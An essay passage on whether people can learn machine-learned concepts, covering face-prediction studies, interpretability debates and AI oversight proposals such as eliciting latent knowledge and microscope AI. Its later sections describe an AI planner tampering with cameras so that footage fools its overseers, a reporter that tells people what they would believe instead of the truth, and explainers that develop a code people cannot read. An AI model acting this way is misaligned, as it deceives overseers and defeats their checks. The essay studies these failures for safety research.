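The closest example of a full loop comes from economics. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) trained a network to predict whether judges in a North Carolina county would jail a defendant before trial, using only the police photograph. The researchers stress that the network does not measure whether a defendant is dangerous. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest.

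Something in the faces was evidently related to the judges' decisions, but sex, age, race, skin tone, ratings such as trustworthiness, and people's own guesses together explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. Participants couldn't find the rest by looking at real photographs. When they had to say which of two defendants a judge had jailed, they were right 51.4% of the time, even with feedback, partly because any two faces differ in many irrelevant ways.

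The researchers therefore used artificial faces. A second network generated realistic faces, and a program altered each one in small steps to raise or lower the first network's prediction. In one example, the predicted chance of jail rose from 13% to 41% between two versions of a face that looked much alike.

Researchers first tried the method on age, a concept everyone has. They altered faces to raise or lower the estimate of a network that predicts age, and told participants only that the pictures in each pair differed in some hidden way. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

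Ludwig and Mullainathan then showed 54 people 50 pairs of faces altered to change the prediction about jail. Participants guessed which face had the higher prediction, and received feedback on their guesses and a small bonus for right answers. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them then said the faces differed in how well groomed the person looked. People who had seen mostly different pairs gave this answer almost as often, so it did not depend on a few odd pictures. Ludwig and Mullainathan had others name the difference because researchers who interpret such pictures themselves may see their own ideas in them.

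Many people can share a mistaken impression, so the researchers tested the name by asking 343 other people to rate how well-groomed defendants looked in about 32,900 real photographs, on a nine-point scale. Better-groomed defendants had lower predictions, but the ratings explained only about 2.5% of the variation in the predictions. That figure is too low because the raters often disagreed, and a rough correction raises it to about 4%.

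For the second round, the researchers had to remove the effect of grooming. They trained a new network on pairs of real defendants, one jailed and one released, who matched in grooming and skin tone, so grooming could not help predict the judge's decision within a pair. Altering a face while holding its grooming constant would have required grooming ratings for the artificial faces, which nobody had made. A program could have estimated the ratings, but small errors would have built up over hundreds of steps and let grooming back in.

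Another 52 people looked at faces altered with the new network. About 22% of their descriptions mentioned a heavy or full face. Ratings of this feature explained 3.8% of the variation in the original network's predictions, and heavier faces had a lower predicted chance of jail. Judges had also jailed heavier-faced and better-groomed defendants less often, though this doesn't prove that either feature caused their decisions.

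Heaviness of face still helped to predict the judges' decisions after the researchers controlled for the network's prediction, so people had named something the network captured only partly. A loop that treated every disagreement with the machine as human error would have corrected them.

Together, the two features explained 6% of the variation in the network's predictions. Adding everything else the researchers had measured raised this to 27%. By a rough calculation, someone who combined the two features as well as possible could tell which of two random defendants had the higher prediction about 58% of the time. The researchers could have continued, but each round adds another feature that the training pairs have to match on. Two nine-point ratings have 81 possible combinations and four have 6,561, so suitable pairs would soon become scarce. Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open how many rounds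 are possible.

They also did not teach the result to anyone. A new group could have learned about grooming and heavy faces, then tried to predict the network's answers for real photographs without feedback. This would have shown whether the words conveyed the network's concepts to someone who had not seen the altered faces.

### Cost and simulated learners

Human tests are expensive partly because people vary so much. Lage and colleagues had hoped to use online workers. In a pilot, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds on questions about one tree and 24 people averaged 30.9 seconds on questions about another, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty. A full run with groups of that size would have cost about 1,000 dollars and might still have been inconclusive. The researchers switched to a small group who took every quiz, so that differences between people mattered less. A teaching experiment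 can't easily do this, because people carry what they have learned from one lesson into the next.

The number of available learners may limit the loop more than money does. Five rounds of 40 people and a final group of 200 would take 400 people. Recruiting that many online is practical, but a team that needs world-class chess players would run out of them in the first round.

Lessons can be tried on simulated learners before they are tested on people. A simulated learner can be a formula for how people update their beliefs, a student network like the one in the AlphaZero study, or a language model that plays a student. It doesn't have to be very accurate to help choose lessons. If a team tests 100 lessons on a simulator whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with how well the lessons work on people, then on standard statistical assumptions the top-scoring lesson will be about 0.75 standard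 deviations better than average for people. A perfect simulator would find one about 2.5 standard deviations better. The weak simulator would still be a poor final test, because most of the variation in its scores is unrelated to how well the lessons work on people.

A developer can also train a model to write explanations that help a simulator. The model answers a question and explains its answer. The simulator reads the explanation and predicts how the model will answer a related question, such as the same question with one detail changed. Training then rewards explanations that lead to correct predictions. A sensible reward is

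simulator's accuracy with the explanation − its accuracy without it

The subtraction matters because a simulator that knows the subject can predict most of an accurate model's answers without help. So the related questions should include some that the model gets wrong.

An explanation can earn this reward without helping a person. It might contain the answers to the related questions, or use words that only language models interpret as intended, such as "lack" for single-sentence answers. Keeping the simulator fixed, as Milli and colleagues did with their student network, makes it less likely that the model and the simulator will develop a code that people can't understand. Testing the explanations on several unrelated simulators would also help, but those simulators might all differ from people in the same ways.

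Earlier experiments give reason to doubt that simulators can replace people. The learner model in the belief projection study could not predict which examples would help when the network was wrong, Milli and colleagues' student network lacked people's bias towards colour, and the language models in the 2025 trial overrated detailed explanations. Each program lacked a human limitation that the lesson had to allow for.

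Lage and colleagues also ran simulations relevant to this choice. They treated one computable measure of a model's simplicity as the true one and examined what happened when the loop used a different one. The wrong measure sometimes ranked the best model far down the list. Applying the right measure to a small sample of cases generally worked better than applying the wrong one to many. This suggests that a small test on people can be more useful than a large test using a poor substitute. But the simulations left out the differences between people that had made the online pilot fail, so they don't show how small the human test can be.

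A team can check a simulator by giving it some of the same lessons as people and comparing the results, scoring the machine's errors separately. The team should repeat the check after training an explainer, because training favors explanations that score unusually well with the simulator, and these may be the ones on which the simulator and people differ most.

### How the loop can mislead

Repeated testing can fit a lesson to the mistakes of the people who test it. Suppose every round of the lesion experiment uses online workers, who tend to judge by colour. The lesson will become very good at correcting that mistake. But dermatologists may already look at borders and rely too much on the lesion's size, in which case the refined lesson won't correct their mistake. Lage and colleagues recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model, whom they expect to know the task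 better and have more patience. In a teaching loop, at least the final group of testers should be drawn from those people.

Reusing test cases can also raise scores without any improvement on other cases, because the team sees which cases people get wrong and adds similar ones to the lesson. Using new cases in each round prevents this. Choosing the best of several lessons exaggerates its quality too. If ten lessons are equally good and each group's average score has a standard error of 3 points, the one with the highest score will look, on average, between 4 and 5 points better than it is. The sealed test corrects this error.

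The team may run out of separating cases. If 5% of lesion photographs separate colour from border, a collection of 1,000 contains about 50, enough for two rounds of 20. The team could produce more by altering photographs, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that this method can show only features the image generator can represent. People might also learn to recognise traces of the editing, so the final test should use real photographs.

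Finally, the machine may change before people finish learning about it. If a round takes three weeks, five rounds take about three and a half months, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. The team can check how much this matters without retesting anyone by running both versions on the same cases. Suppose taught people agree with the old version on 90% of cases, and the new version gives a different answer on 5% of them. If there are only two possible answers, people's agreement with the new version must be between 85% and 95%. The team should also compare the versions on separating cases, because the new version may have dropped the concept people learned even if few of its answers changed overall.

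Kim and colleagues imagine a model that has learned from a project's whole history, including its experiments, code changes and discussions, and could help developers keep up with such changes. A doctor who has learned something true about lesions needs this help less, because that knowledge stays useful after the classifier is gone. An overseer who has learned that hair misleads the classifier has to check after every update whether it still does.

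## Are there machine concepts that people cannot learn?

Although one clear success proves that people can learn a concept, repeated failures to teach it don't prove that it is unlearnable, because a different lesson might have worked. An argument that people can't learn a concept therefore has to rest on the known limits of human learners. The concept might have too many parts to hold in mind, depend on signals people can't perceive, take more experience than a lifetime allows, or have no short description.

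### Too many parts to hold in mind

Suppose that dull skin is a good sign in large peaches and a bad one in small peaches, that ripeness reverses this pattern, and that two more features complicate it further. No feature is informative by itself, so the sorter has to consider all five together. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of patterns like this. People were less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five.

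The limit applies only to parts that the learner has to treat separately. A fluent reader takes in "peach" as one word instead of five letters, and a chess master can see a king sheltered behind three pawns as a single unit. Whether a concept is too large therefore depends partly on what the learner already knows.

### Signals that people cannot perceive

Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made changes to photographs that were too small for people to notice but led a network to give the wrong label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. This training set would have looked like nonsense to a person, yet the new network correctly labelled about 63% of unaltered photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. The invisible patterns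 must therefore carry real information about what is in a picture.

People can sometimes get around this obstacle with an instrument, such as a camera that shows infrared light in visible colours. They may also assume that they can't see a signal when they just haven't noticed it. Ophthalmologists had looked at retinas for their whole careers without seeing a difference between men's and women's, but they learned to see one in about 15 minutes.

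### More experience than a lifetime allows

AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself while learning chess. That is more than 200 times as many as a person would play in 50 years at ten games a day, which comes to about 180,000.

But a learner with a teacher needs much less experience than the teacher did. The student networks in the AlphaZero study learned a concept from a small set of positions, and in the threshold example the learner got as much from two chosen numbers as from 1,000 random ones. So long training is a serious obstacle only if nobody can condense what it produced.

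Mathematicians already use a proof that very few people have ever understood in full. The original proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Mathematicians as a community can use it because different people understand different parts. Shared understanding may be enough for science, but it doesn't help a doctor who has to judge a case alone.

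### No short description

*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) identified about 12,000 genetic variants that together account for around 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Nearly all of them have tiny effects. Anyone can understand that many small effects add up, but no one could learn to predict height by studying the variants and adding up their effects mentally. A network might sort peaches in a similar way, by combining a very large number of small clues.

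Schut and colleagues' definition requires a concept to leave out irrelevant detail, so a large collection of clues may not count as a concept. Such a collection could still be the reason a machine outperforms people. The most accurate retinal networks may rely on one, or they may use a few simple differences that nobody has found yet.

Researchers can look for a short description by fitting simpler models to the machine's answers. Vinuesa and colleagues describe methods that start with a library of possible terms and find the equation that needs the fewest of them. If a rule with three features reproduces 95% of the peach program's answers and a rule with 30 features reproduces 97%, the program has a short, nearly complete description. If three features reproduce 60%, 30 reproduce 65%, and it takes 3,000 to reach 95%, the program looks more like the genetics of height.

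The result depends on which features the researchers start with. A video of a swinging pendulum contains thousands of changing pixels, and a rule stated in pixels would be enormous. Vinuesa and colleagues use this example to show how a network can compress the video into two numbers, the pendulum's angle and how fast that angle changes. A short equation then describes the motion. A long description may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right concepts to write it in, and no general method can prove that a shorter one doesn't exist.

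### Teaching what lies just beyond the learner

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1930s that testing what children can do alone misses much of what they are ready to learn. He imagined two children who both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old. With some help, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the range between what a learner can do alone and with help the *zone of proximal development*. The first child's zone covers four years and the second's only one, so they need different lessons.

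Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the AlphaZero study, has applied this idea to machine concepts. She has redirected her interpretability work towards passing on at least some of a network's knowledge, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. The aim is to choose concepts just outside what the learner knows. The tests on student networks in the AlphaZero study can be read as a way to find such concepts, because they ruled out material too easy or too hard for the student. But a grandmaster's zone may differ from a student network's.

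Each successful lesson moves the zone, so a chain of lessons might reach concepts that no single lesson could. Suppose a concept has 64 parts and a learner can combine four things at a time. If the parts divide neatly into groups of four, 16 lessons can teach one group each. Four more lessons can combine those groups, and a last one can combine the results, for a total of 21. This works because the learner comes to treat each group as one item, as a reader does with the letters of a word. It fails if the meaning of every part depends on all the others, because then no group makes sense by itself.

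Long chains of lessons can also lose most of their learners. If each lesson works for 95% of the people who take it, and everyone needs all 21, only about 34% will reach the end. If learners take a test after each lesson and can repeat a failed lesson once, with the same chance of success, about 95% will. A chain also requires simpler concepts to teach along the way, and a mass of 12,000 small effects may not have any.

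### Why the taught concepts are a poor sample

Only about 17 of every 1,000 candidate concepts passed the filters in the AlphaZero study. Even if people could learn all of those, we wouldn't know whether they could learn the other 98%. The rejected candidates are not necessarily hard, since a candidate could also fail by being too easy. The experiment is therefore consistent with people being able to learn nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts or very few of them.

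The search method also affects which concepts researchers find. Schut and colleagues looked for straight directions in a network's activations. In *the world inside neural networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a network whose representation of a car's position did not follow a straight line. When researchers moved the activations in a straight line from one position to another, the output became garbled along the way, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. A search for straight directions could therefore miss position, a concept any child understands, and might also miss concepts that nobody could understand.

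### Warnings from physics and mathematics

Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, probably soon. Newsroom America reports that he calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles. He also thinks that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Teaching these solutions would still be difficult, because science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and a physicist who could use a method but not explain it would struggle to convince colleagues.

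Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, an essay from March 2026, applies a similar worry to all of science, but focuses on the output of AI scientists rather than their internal workings. AI systems may express their findings in concepts that don't correspond to ours, or in forms that suit other AI systems better than people. Useful discoveries could then go unnoticed in material that no human institution can interpret. The essay compares this with the scientific revolutions the philosopher Thomas Kuhn described, in which a field replaces its basic concepts. Such changes used to take generations, but AI systems might bring them about in months. The essay recommends building archives for machine-generated findings and separate systems to explain them.

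Some of the essay's examples support a less pessimistic conclusion. It notes that top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with programs whose moves they often can't fully explain. It also describes metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works. Metformin's use is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret, since a clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. Kuhn's revolutions also show that people can learn concepts that once seemed alien. Quantum mechanics, for example, baffled many physicists at first, but undergraduates now learn to use it.

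Mathematics offers a more direct test, because proofs are meant to be read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, but mathematicians often need months or years to review a major result.

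Many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. But a valid proof may teach people very little. In 1976, mathematicians used a computer to check more than a thousand cases and prove that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody has since found a proof that people can check without a computer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups of related results, and that a person edited the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function to make it easier to read.

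When the manuscripts appeared, mathematicians had not independently confirmed the main claims, and the advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them. The release is therefore evidence that machines can write mathematics faster than people can absorb it, but not that people cannot understand it. If a specialist needed a month to absorb each manuscript, 60 specialists could absorb all 722 in about a year. OpenAI says it will fund workshops on understanding major results produced by AI.

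### Whether different learners find the same abstractions

A more hopeful view, which AI researchers call the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, is that the structure of the world leads very different learners to the same concepts. The air in a room contains a huge number of molecules, but someone deciding whether to open a window needs only a few summaries, such as the temperature. Any learner with limited memory has a reason to find those summaries. If the hypothesis is true, most of a machine's concepts should be ones that people already have or could recognise.

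Some of the earlier examples fit this view. AlphaZero developed many human chess concepts without seeing human games, and AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that Go players had refined over centuries. The German pathologists who noticed tumour cells touching fat had found nearly the same feature as a network did.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) used captioned photographs to test for convergence between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. It measured whether the photographs that one network treated as similar had captions that the other treated as similar. Language models that performed better at language also agreed more with the image networks, although neither kind had learned from the other. But agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper leaves open whether the shortfall from 1 is noise or a real difference.

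Agreement between machines also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Changes to a photograph that people can't see often fool several separately trained networks in the same way, so those networks must have converged on patterns that no person uses. Lomasov and colleagues found that human concepts were harder to recover from a chess program's deeper layers. Learners may form the most similar abstractions when they have similar senses and tasks. If so, there could be many concepts that only machines have.

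### Neurons with one main job

Another reason for optimism comes from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who previously worked at OpenAI. A *neuron* is a unit that computes one of the activations in a network's layer. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which researchers call *polysemanticity*. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. If so, a person who studies one neuron at a time will see a mix of unrelated concepts.

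Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) argues that most neurons respond to one main concept and things related to it. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata helped write the 2020 paper that presented this neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now thinks it responds to a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. Cammarata says he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the network.

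Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gains related meanings as it learns. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes his example of a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr". People couldn't perceive that connection directly, but they could understand it once a tool had revealed it.

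The numbers in the essay don't measure progress on one fixed task, as thezvi also warns, because the tools and the standard for success have changed since 2023. That year, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to the Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he puts the figure at about 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

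Other evidence supports the older account. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used a second network to re-express the activations of InceptionV1's early layers as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. This split some mixed neurons into features with clearer meanings and revealed curve detectors that nobody had found by examining neurons one at a time. Cammarata could reply that some of the separated features are branches of one broader concept, but that would not explain why the missing curve detectors were hard to see.

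Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Nanda as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The definition matters for the "do it yourself" neuron, which Cammarata can count as having one concept with an offshoot. Someone who has learned only that the neuron detects "iy" will fail to predict its response to the full phrase.

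Nanda also doubts that understanding individual neurons can guarantee a complete picture. He gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could help carry out a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a concept may involve many more than two. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026). Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be about right, because a person can know the main meaning of most neurons and still not know what they compute together.

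Simple neurons could together form a concept that has no short description. If a person spent one minute learning what each neuron in GPT-2 XL does, the whole network would take about 5,100 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. Frontier models have millions of neurons. Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could mean. His evidence comes mostly from networks trained on human writing and photographs, where we should expect many familiar concepts, so it applies less to a network that learned physics from raw measurements.

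### Observations that would separate the two views

In the most useful experiment, researchers would teach people a random sample of a machine's concepts, including those they would normally discard as too strange. Suppose they taught 50 concepts, gave each the same amount of teaching, and found that people could apply 40 of them to new cases. People could then probably learn between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of the machine's concepts this way, which would be strong evidence for the optimists. If people could learn only five, the researchers would need to examine why they failed to learn the rest. Better grouping might help with a concept that has too many parts, and an instrument might help with a signal people can't see, but neither would help much with a concept made up of thousands of small effects.

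Repeating the experiment on increasingly strong versions of one program would show how the share of its concepts that people can learn changes as it improves. That share should hold steady or rise if machines and people converge on the same abstractions. It should fall if machines move away from human concepts once they surpass people, as Hewitt and colleagues expect. The program should have learned without human examples, since otherwise it might share our concepts only because it copied them.

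Researchers could settle part of the dispute over neurons by giving people Cammarata's descriptions and asking them to predict which new passages would activate each neuron. Some of the passages should activate the neuron only weakly, because a description may fit only the strongest responses. People could then try to predict how the model's behaviour would change if researchers switched off several neurons at once. If people succeeded on single neurons but failed on combinations, that would support Nanda's view.

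Mathematicians will have learned something from the model's manuscripts if they begin to use its methods, without its help, to solve problems it never worked on. If in several years they still cite its theorems only because a computer has checked them, Krenn's warning will have come true in mathematics before any other field.

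## Would learning an AI's concepts help people oversee it?

A mathematician can rely on a theorem that nobody understands if a computer has checked the proof. People who oversee an AI system rarely have such a check. They often have to approve or reject a plan before anyone can see how it turns out, and if the plan depends on a concept they lack, they can only judge it by how it looks.

An overseer in this position can reject a good plan or approve a harmful one. Someone who had to approve AlphaZero's moves might well have rejected its slow queen retreat, the only plan that kept White's advantage, in favor of the natural pawn capture. Rejecting a good plan usually just wastes an opportunity. Approving a harmful plan that looks good is more dangerous, and a system that searches for plans people like may find many of these.

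### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the danger with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Another part searches for a sequence whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people rate only the footage.

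Good footage may mean that the diamond is safe, that a thief has swapped it for a fake, or that somebody has tampered with the camera. Suppose the search covers a million sequences, of which 20 produce perfect footage by protecting the diamond and 80 by tampering with the camera. Fewer than one sequence in 10,000 involves tampering, but if the system picks at random among those with perfect footage, it has an 80% chance of tampering.

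More cameras would help, but a system that plans well enough might find a way to fool them all, so Christiano and colleagues turn to the predictor instead. It could not predict what a tampered camera will show unless its internal workings somehow reflected the tampering. In this sense it "knows" about the tampering, and the researchers want to train it to report what it knows. They add a second output, the *reporter*, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it honestly answered "no", an overseer could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

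If developers could build an honest reporter, overseers could do without many of the machine's concepts. But developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe. It answers correctly in every training case but wrongly whenever the footage would fool a person. If people mislabel a few training cases, the human simulator will score better than the direct translator, because it copies their mistakes.

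The sorter who learned colour instead of stems had the same problem, but here the machine is the learner. Its teachers need to label cases where the two reporters give different answers, but they can't do so correctly, because all of them are cases that would fool the teachers too.

### Teaching the people who write the labels

Christiano and colleagues first consider asking a trusted person to operate the vault and try to fool the others. She knows when she has tampered with the camera, so she can correctly label cases that would mislead an observer. But she can use only tricks that a person could think of. A reporter that simulated a person checking for every trick a human could have used would pass all her tests, but would still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody knows.

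The next strategy is for AI assistants to help people learn more. The assistants would speed up what the researchers loosely call "doing science", which includes making observations, proposing hypotheses and running experiments. The operator could then devise and label kinds of tampering that she couldn't before, and the reporter could learn from those labels. Teaching her would therefore help oversight even if she never judged a plan herself, because the reporter's training would cover more cases.

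The researchers then describe how this strategy could fail. The predictor learned through *gradient descent*, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, while people improve their understanding through changes they can follow. There is no reason to expect the two processes to find the same things for the same effort, and gradient descent could take much less effort for some kinds of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues' example is a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train. If the vault's planner exploited a fact that science had not discovered within the budget, neither the people nor a reporter that imitated them would notice. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the same gap between what gradient descent can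 build and what scientific inquiry that people can follow can build with similar computing resources.

This argument depends heavily on the budget. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the same system without safeguards, because developers may otherwise choose the cheaper system. If the system cost 100 million dollars to train, and teaching people everything relevant to its plans cost another 300 million, the strategy would fail by their standard, but a government that could afford 400 million dollars could still use it.

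The argument is otherwise favorable to teaching, since it assumes that the assistants are honest and do their best to explain what they find, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. It also assumes that the missing knowledge matters to the plan. People could lack most of what the predictor had learned and still catch every case of tampering, as long as none of the tampering depended on what they didn't know.

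Christiano and colleagues present the scenario as plausible and do not estimate how likely it is. They reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one realistic case that defeats it, because a method that works on systems about as capable as people could fail soon afterwards, before there is time to develop another. The counterexample therefore shows that teaching by way of science can't guarantee safety in the worst case while remaining competitive, but it doesn't show how often teaching would work.

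People may be able to learn what a machine knows more quickly by examining the finished network than by rediscovering that knowledge themselves. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the computer code for a simulation of our universe. Working out the universe's rules from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but someone who could watch the code run might recognise what it described in a few years. AlphaZero's student networks give this some support, because they learned concepts much faster than the full program had. But they were far more like their teacher than people are, and the researchers had already done the work of finding the concepts.

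### Searching for the best instructions

Paul Christiano had earlier proposed searching directly for knowledge that people can use. Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, using dog breeds as an example. In one set of labelled photographs, every husky stands on snow. We want to label a second set, in which some huskies stand on grass. An ordinary network might learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky, which works perfectly on the first set. People would find this rule absurd and would expect the label to depend on the dog.

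Imitative generalisation looks for a text z that tells people how to label the photographs. The text should seem plausible to people before they see the data, and people who follow it should predict the labels in D well. The best text, z*, is the one that maximises

M_prior(z) + Σ M_L(y | x, z)

The sum runs over every photograph x in D and its label y. M_prior(z) is the log probability that people would give to the instructions z in advance. M_L(y | x, z) is the log probability that they would give to the label y if they saw x and believed z. People can't judge millions of candidate texts, so the developers train two models to imitate their judgements. During the search, the developers collect new judgements from people on the texts then being considered and retrain both models on them.

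People then use z* to label photographs from D′, and a final model learns to imitate those labels. This model never has to generalize from snow to grass by itself, because it trains on the kind of photograph it will later label, and people have already decided how the instructions apply to those photographs.

A small calculation shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose people give "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and the rule about white pixels 1 in a million. If readers of either text give the right label a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 photographs, the description scores higher, with a total of about −17.4 against −24.4 for the pixel rule. But the pixel rule might be easier to apply. If its readers gave each right label a probability of 0.97, its total would rise to −16.9, higher than the description's. People's sense of what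 is plausible therefore keeps a bad rule from being chosen only if the rule doesn't fit the data much better.

In teaching terms, z is a lesson, and the search scores each lesson by how well people predict after reading it. This gives the method an advantage over asking a machine to justify its predictions, because a machine can predict accurately and still give an explanation unrelated to how it made them. In imitative generalisation, an empty explanation scores badly because people have to make the predictions from it.

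Barnes describes the method as a research proposal with serious open questions, several of them about the text z. If z held everything a large network knows, it might take too long to read, though AI assistants could help people find the relevant parts. Searching through texts is also hard, because gradient descent works by making tiny adjustments to numbers, and there is no equally simple way to improve a paragraph. Barnes thinks the biggest problem is that words may convey some knowledge very inefficiently. Most people would learn to recognise a husky faster from pictures than from a description, and it is much less clear what would help them with protein folding.

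Barnes therefore also considers letting z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A person could use the part that detects ears without knowing how it works, much as a blind person could label photographs using a device that reported floppy ears and fluffy coats. But the notes might be false, and the network would do just as well on D if someone labelled its snow detector "husky detector". A careful reader might notice that the supposed husky detector responds when no part of the network has detected ears or a tail. Nobody knows what sort of notes would let people check a large network in this way.

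The method may also miss machine-unique knowledge, because it favours instructions that people find plausible, and people have often found true ideas implausible at first. Most physicists in 1890 would have given quantum mechanics a very low prior. Enough data can overcome a low prior, but there may not be enough for a concept that matters in only a few cases.

Christiano and colleagues raise the other objection, which is that the most predictive instructions might not use familiar concepts at all. People could follow them to predict the vault's footage, perhaps by calculating how billions of particles move, and still have no way to tell which particles are the diamond. The researchers hope that people would recognise the right correspondence between the instructions and familiar concepts once they found it, but want a procedure for finding it that works for any set of instructions.

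### Learning from a model and acting without it

The chess grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas and then played without its help. *Microscope AI* would make this the normal way to use a powerful system. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes the idea as Hubinger understands it from Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. Developers would train a model to predict some body of data, study its internal workings to see what it had learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do. The model would take no actions. Hubinger contrasts Google Translate, which gives people translations, with a tool that would give them all the knowledge of language that Google Translate contains.

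In the vault, people would study the predictor to learn how thieves might get in and how cameras fail, then design the defences themselves, so no AI would be searching for plans that look good on camera. Barnes lists two safety advantages of microscope AI: nobody has to deploy a system that acts in the world, and people can inspect each piece of knowledge before they rely on it. Developers would still have to check that the predictor wasn't carrying out plans of its own. It may be hard to separate predicting from planning, because a model that can answer "Which action would work best here?" has to do some kind of search.

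The main objection is that people who use microscope AI would be outcompeted by people who let their AI systems act. According to Hubinger, Olah largely agrees and puts more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release. Olah also thinks a group with a strong lead over its competitors might manage to use only microscope AI for some time. The approach suits slow decisions better than fast ones. A company that makes a handful of large decisions a year has time to have people study each one, but a vault's security system that must respond to an intruder within a second leaves no time for that.

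The medical studies suggest the loss would vary. People who had learned about retinas still performed well below the best networks, but in colon cancer a single feature that pathologists could describe was almost as informative as the whole network.

Part of a machine's advantage may be its speed, which people can't acquire by studying its output. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change others' minds about British policy questions. Forty-three elite debaters whom the AI had beaten then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 percentage point, which could be chance,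 and the AI remained about 4 points ahead. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote about 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds.

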